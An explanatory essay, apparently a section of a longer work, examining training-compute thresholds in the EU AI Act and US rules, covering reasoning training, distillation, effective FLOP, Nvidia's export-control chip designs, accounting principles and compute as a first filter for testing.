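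When Barak wrote this, developers spent over 99.9% of training steps on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later stages, which turned the model into a helpful assistant, added little intelligence in his view but could make it much more useful. In public chatbot rankings, small, well-tuned models competed fairly well with models that had at least ten times as many parameters. Ten times the parameters means roughly 100 times the training compute, because larger models also train on more text.

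Barak claims only that FLOPs are a *local* unit, and the weighted sums from earlier sections show why that restriction matters. If every developer splits compute between training stages in the same proportions, total compute is a fair guide to capability, even if some stages contribute much more per operation than others. The total becomes misleading when developers choose different splits.

### Unequal returns and uncounted compute

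In a 2025 analysis, the research organisation Epoch AI and AI policy writers from Google DeepMind estimated that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. They argued that training compute had been getting worse as a proxy since then.

One reason is reasoning training, the reinforcement learning described in the section on token penalties. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o scores 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while the reasoning model o1-high scores 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Using that compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

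The compute figures are estimates, because OpenAI hasn't published them, and it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Part of the gain also comes from the extra computation o1-high does at run time, before it answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a somewhat better example because its base model is known. Its score on the AIME 2024 maths contest rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

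Suppose, for illustration, that one operation of reasoning training adds as much capability as ten of pretraining. Model A uses 11 × 10²⁵ operations, all on pretraining. Model B uses 5 × 10²⁵ on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reasoning. A is above the American line and B is below it, at 7 × 10²⁵, yet B has the equivalent of 25 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining, more than twice as much as A. (Real contributions don't simply add up like this, since reasoning training works only on a strong base model.)

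Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't continue for long, because reasoning training would soon take up most of the compute budget and could then grow only as fast as the budget. If developers then settle on similar splits between pretraining and reasoning training, total compute could become a better proxy again, though a given total would mean a more capable model than in 2023.

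The second problem is that the total can leave out some compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. Counting only the student's training therefore records less than a thirtieth of the compute both models needed. A total can also miss the compute used to generate synthetic text for training and to build reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, but the US order did not.

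These omissions vary widely in size. For phi-4, known for its heavy use of synthetic data, generating that data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Leaving it out would rarely change which side of a threshold a model falls on, because the European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but leaving out a teacher model's compute easily could.

A model's abilities also depend on what people connect it to. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at coding, without further training, by giving them access to a programmer's files and tools. Models can also do better by thinking for longer, which takes more inference, the computation that a finished model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing thresholds, finds that every regime counts training compute and none imposes duties based on inference.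 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference have become relatively more important.

None of this required anyone to respond to a threshold. Developers adopted these methods because they make models better or cheaper.

### Effective FLOP

One proposed correction is to multiply the count by a factor for better methods:

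effective FLOP = FLOP × efficiency multiplier

If a new method needs 10²⁵ FLOPs to match an older one that used 4 × 10²⁵, the multiplier is 4. AI companies have used effective compute, which accounts for such multipliers, in their safety policies. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Thomas Larsen quotes Anthropic's definition of effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. He also quotes OpenAI's commitment to run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, and notes that OpenAI didn't define the term.

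Larsen objects that the multiplier isn't a single number, partly because it depends on the benchmark. Companies often measure progress by how well a model predicts text, but letting a model reason step by step greatly improves its performance on tasks without improving that measure. Suppose a new technique has a multiplier of 2 on one test and 10 on another. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs then has an effective count of either 4 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶, so whether it crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ depends on the test used.

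The multiplier also depends on scale. Suppose the error falls as C^−0.05 with the old method and as C^−0.06 with the new one, where C is compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs. To match the new method at C, the old one needs C^1.2, so the multiplier is C^0.2, which is about 4 at 10²³ FLOPs and about 16 at 10²⁶. If the old method stops improving, the multiplier can reach a million even though the two models differ only slightly in capability. Larsen points to transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network), whose measured curves aren't parallel either.

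The third dependence is on the baseline, because someone has to say which techniques count as improvements and which were already there.

Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly, for example by running thorough evaluations after every five-point gain on a cheap test. He accepts that benchmarks are easier to game than FLOPs. But effective FLOP doesn't prevent this gaming, because a developer who made a model do badly on the chosen benchmark would also lower its effective FLOP. Effective FLOP also lacks the main practical advantage of raw compute, which a developer can calculate before training. The developer has to train something to learn the multiplier, and a value from small models may not hold for a large one.

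A commenter asked why regulators shouldn't use actual FLOPs. Larsen answered that after a big improvement in methods, two models with the same FLOP count could differ widely in capability. Both describe a real problem, and a regularly updated threshold on actual FLOPs may be the better compromise.

### Which way should the line move?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date even without new kinds of training. Compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), so more models pass the threshold every year. Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. At the historical rate, that would offset about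 20 months of growth.

As training methods improve, a regulator who wants to catch every model with a given capability has to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for that capability halves every year, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOPs can do after three years what used to take 10²⁵, so the threshold has to fall by a factor of eight.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on the objective. It should rise if V is a model's position relative to the most advanced ones. It should fall if V is the ability to help someone build a weapon, since that ability is no less dangerous when newer models are more capable. The AI Act allows both readings. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Adopting either Erben's proposal or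 its opposite would therefore involve choosing an objective.

The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

If better methods helped all developers equally, adjusting the compute threshold would fully correct for them, because compute counts would still rank models from the same date correctly. Epoch AI makes this point about progress in pretraining. Adjusting the threshold can't correct the compute count when one model gains ten times as much capability per operation as another.

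### How chipmakers responded to export limits

This kind of drift happens with or without a rule. Deliberate responses to training thresholds are harder to document. A developer might keep a model just under the threshold or choose a method that the compute count omits, but these choices also save money, so an outsider can't easily tell why the developer made them.

US limits on chip exports to China provide much better evidence, because the government published the limits and the manufacturer published what it built. In October 2022, the US restricted chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The performance score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second, so the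 rule covered it.

Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market:

| Chip | Performance score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for China | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China from 2023 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The A800 and H800 kept the full score but had slower links between chips. The slower links reduced their value for training very large models, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but reduced it much less for work that fits on a few chips.

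In October 2023, the US dropped the link speed from the test and restricted chips by their score and by their score per square millimetre. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800. One of its limits was a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance but faster memory. As the section on neural network design explained, memory traffic usually limits a language model's speed when it generates text for a few users at a time, so the H20 can do that job about as well as an H100.

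This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, done openly and legally. Both times, Nvidia cut one of the figures in the rule to below its limit (a third below for the A800 and H800, and about 1% below for the H20) and kept or improved the chip's other features. The second rule still reduced the capability it measured, since an H20 is far worse for training than an H100. But its measure was a poor proxy for a chip's usefulness in running models, which mattered more as reasoning models spread.

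*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with the export rules. The limits therefore didn't prevent capable models, but they may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what the same companies would have trained with unrestricted chips.

Policy has since moved away from a fixed limit. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. It also withdrew the "diffusion" framework of January 2025, which would have used compute to limit exports of chips and model weights. In December 2025, it approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, again for a share of revenue. The H200 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit.

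Gupta and Reddie blame this instability on the proxy. They argue that the government never defined the misuse it wanted to prevent, so compute gradually became the objective, and officials could trade it off against industrial interests. That is plausible, although a government that had defined misuse precisely could also have decided that the money was worth more than preventing it.

They also object that small models can be dangerous, and cite Ukraine's use of models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. Such systems matter a great deal in war, but a threshold for general-purpose models was unlikely to catch them, so a regulator worried about them needs a separate rule.

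### Closing gaps in the count

A threshold invites less gaming if everyone has to count the same things. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for this:

1. Count everything the developer spends on a model's development, including data generation, teacher models and abandoned attempts.
2. Leave out resources that others have released openly for free.
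3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require itemised reports that someone can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

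Their example of a narrow count is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million, but the model had learned from a stronger reasoning model whose development was not included in that figure. The example shows how much a count can omit, but as far as anyone knows, DeepSeek wasn't trying to get under a legal threshold, and its report said that the figure excluded earlier research.

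The first principle makes the count harder to game but less accurate. Suppose one developer trains ten models with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs each and releases the best, while another trains only one such model and gets an equally good result by luck. The full count is ten times higher for the first developer, although the released models are equally capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out discarded attempts, which would make the two counts equal. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could then move much of a project into the exempt categories. If the purpose is to avoid missing dangerous models, counting discarded attempts is safer because its errors mostly make counts too high.

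The exemption for open resources exists partly because nobody can trace how much compute went into most of them, and partly because everyone can already use them. But a developer could exploit it by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months.

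If safety work counts toward a compute or cost threshold, more testing could push a model over it, which gives developers a reason to test less. Exempting safety work removes that incentive. But the same work can make a model both safer and more capable, and companies can present ordinary development as safety work. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to justify each exemption in an auditable report.

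The sixth principle combines two imperfect proxies because some activities use a lot of compute but little money, and others the reverse. If exceeding either threshold triggers the rules, a developer has to stay below both to avoid them. California's revenue condition has the opposite effect, because the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so staying below either one is enough to avoid those duties.

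Accounting rules also need someone to check the reported figures. Ansari found that the EU and the former US regime both relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, which gives an upper limit on the operations a customer can have run, but those records don't cover a developer's own data centres or combine use across several providers. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but one estimate in Ansari's survey is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

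### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds can be defended even if FLOPs are an inaccurate measure of danger. Suppose ten of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a compute threshold picks out 60 models, including nine of the ten. Although 51 of the 60 are harmless, using the threshold to decide which models to test would catch 90% of the dangerous ones while testing only 6% of the models. The tests then measure capability more directly, so the order and ratios of the compute counts no longer matter.

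A filter's most important errors are the dangerous models it misses. Their number depends on the same constant as a cap's guarantee: α, the smallest amount of counted compute per unit of capability. If a new method cuts α by a factor of 30, as distillation might when nobody counts the teacher model's compute, a threshold of 10²⁶ has to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ to give the same protection. That is below the current European threshold and would flag many more harmless models. A filter can tolerate many false alarms, but at some point the testing costs more than regulators or developers will accept.

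The AI Act already works partly like a filter. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. The first correction is more likely to happen than the second, because companies have a reason to contest the presumption for a harmless model but no reason to report a dangerous one below the threshold. The Commission and its panel have to find those models themselves.

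Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argued for compute thresholds in 2024 because compute correlates with capability and risk, and can be quantified, measured early and verified by outsiders. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they learn evaluation results only after training and the number of users only after release. Both come too late for duties that apply during training.

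Thresholds also exempt most developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This supports the American threshold better than the European one if Bertuzzi's figure of tens of models is right.

Sara Hooker reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), she holds that policymakers should avoid compute thresholds because they are poor proxies for risk, and researchers have not reached a consensus.

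Bommasani and colleagues come down between the two. They list several weaknesses of compute thresholds:

- Models for text, images and other kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute.
- More efficient algorithms make frequent updates necessary.
- The count ignores how developers release a model and how people use it.
- Developers are moving computation from training to inference.
- Distillation and synthetic data make the accounting complicated.

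They conclude that regulators shouldn't use training compute alone, and that if regulators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply.

This disagreement is partly about which objective compute should stand in for. Hooker is concerned with risk, which depends on who uses a model and for what, and a count of training operations can't measure that. Heim and Koessler's case for compute is strongest when the objective is capability. A regulator could accept both arguments by using compute to choose which models to test, and basing any restriction on the test results and on how people use the model.

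The remaining disagreement is factual, mainly about whether dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI expects that they will probably continue to. If so, a threshold can be useful even if it misses some later models, because it gives governments warning. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the compute needed for it halves every year. Developers could then reproduce it with 10²⁵ FLOPs after about 3.3 years, which gives governments time to prepare for models that fall below the threshold. Faster progress shortens the warning, and a low-compute reasoning stage or a distilled copy could shorten it to months.

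Neither side knows yet how many dangerous models a threshold misses. Finding out would mean running the same capability tests on a sample of models below the threshold, which their developers are not required to do under it.
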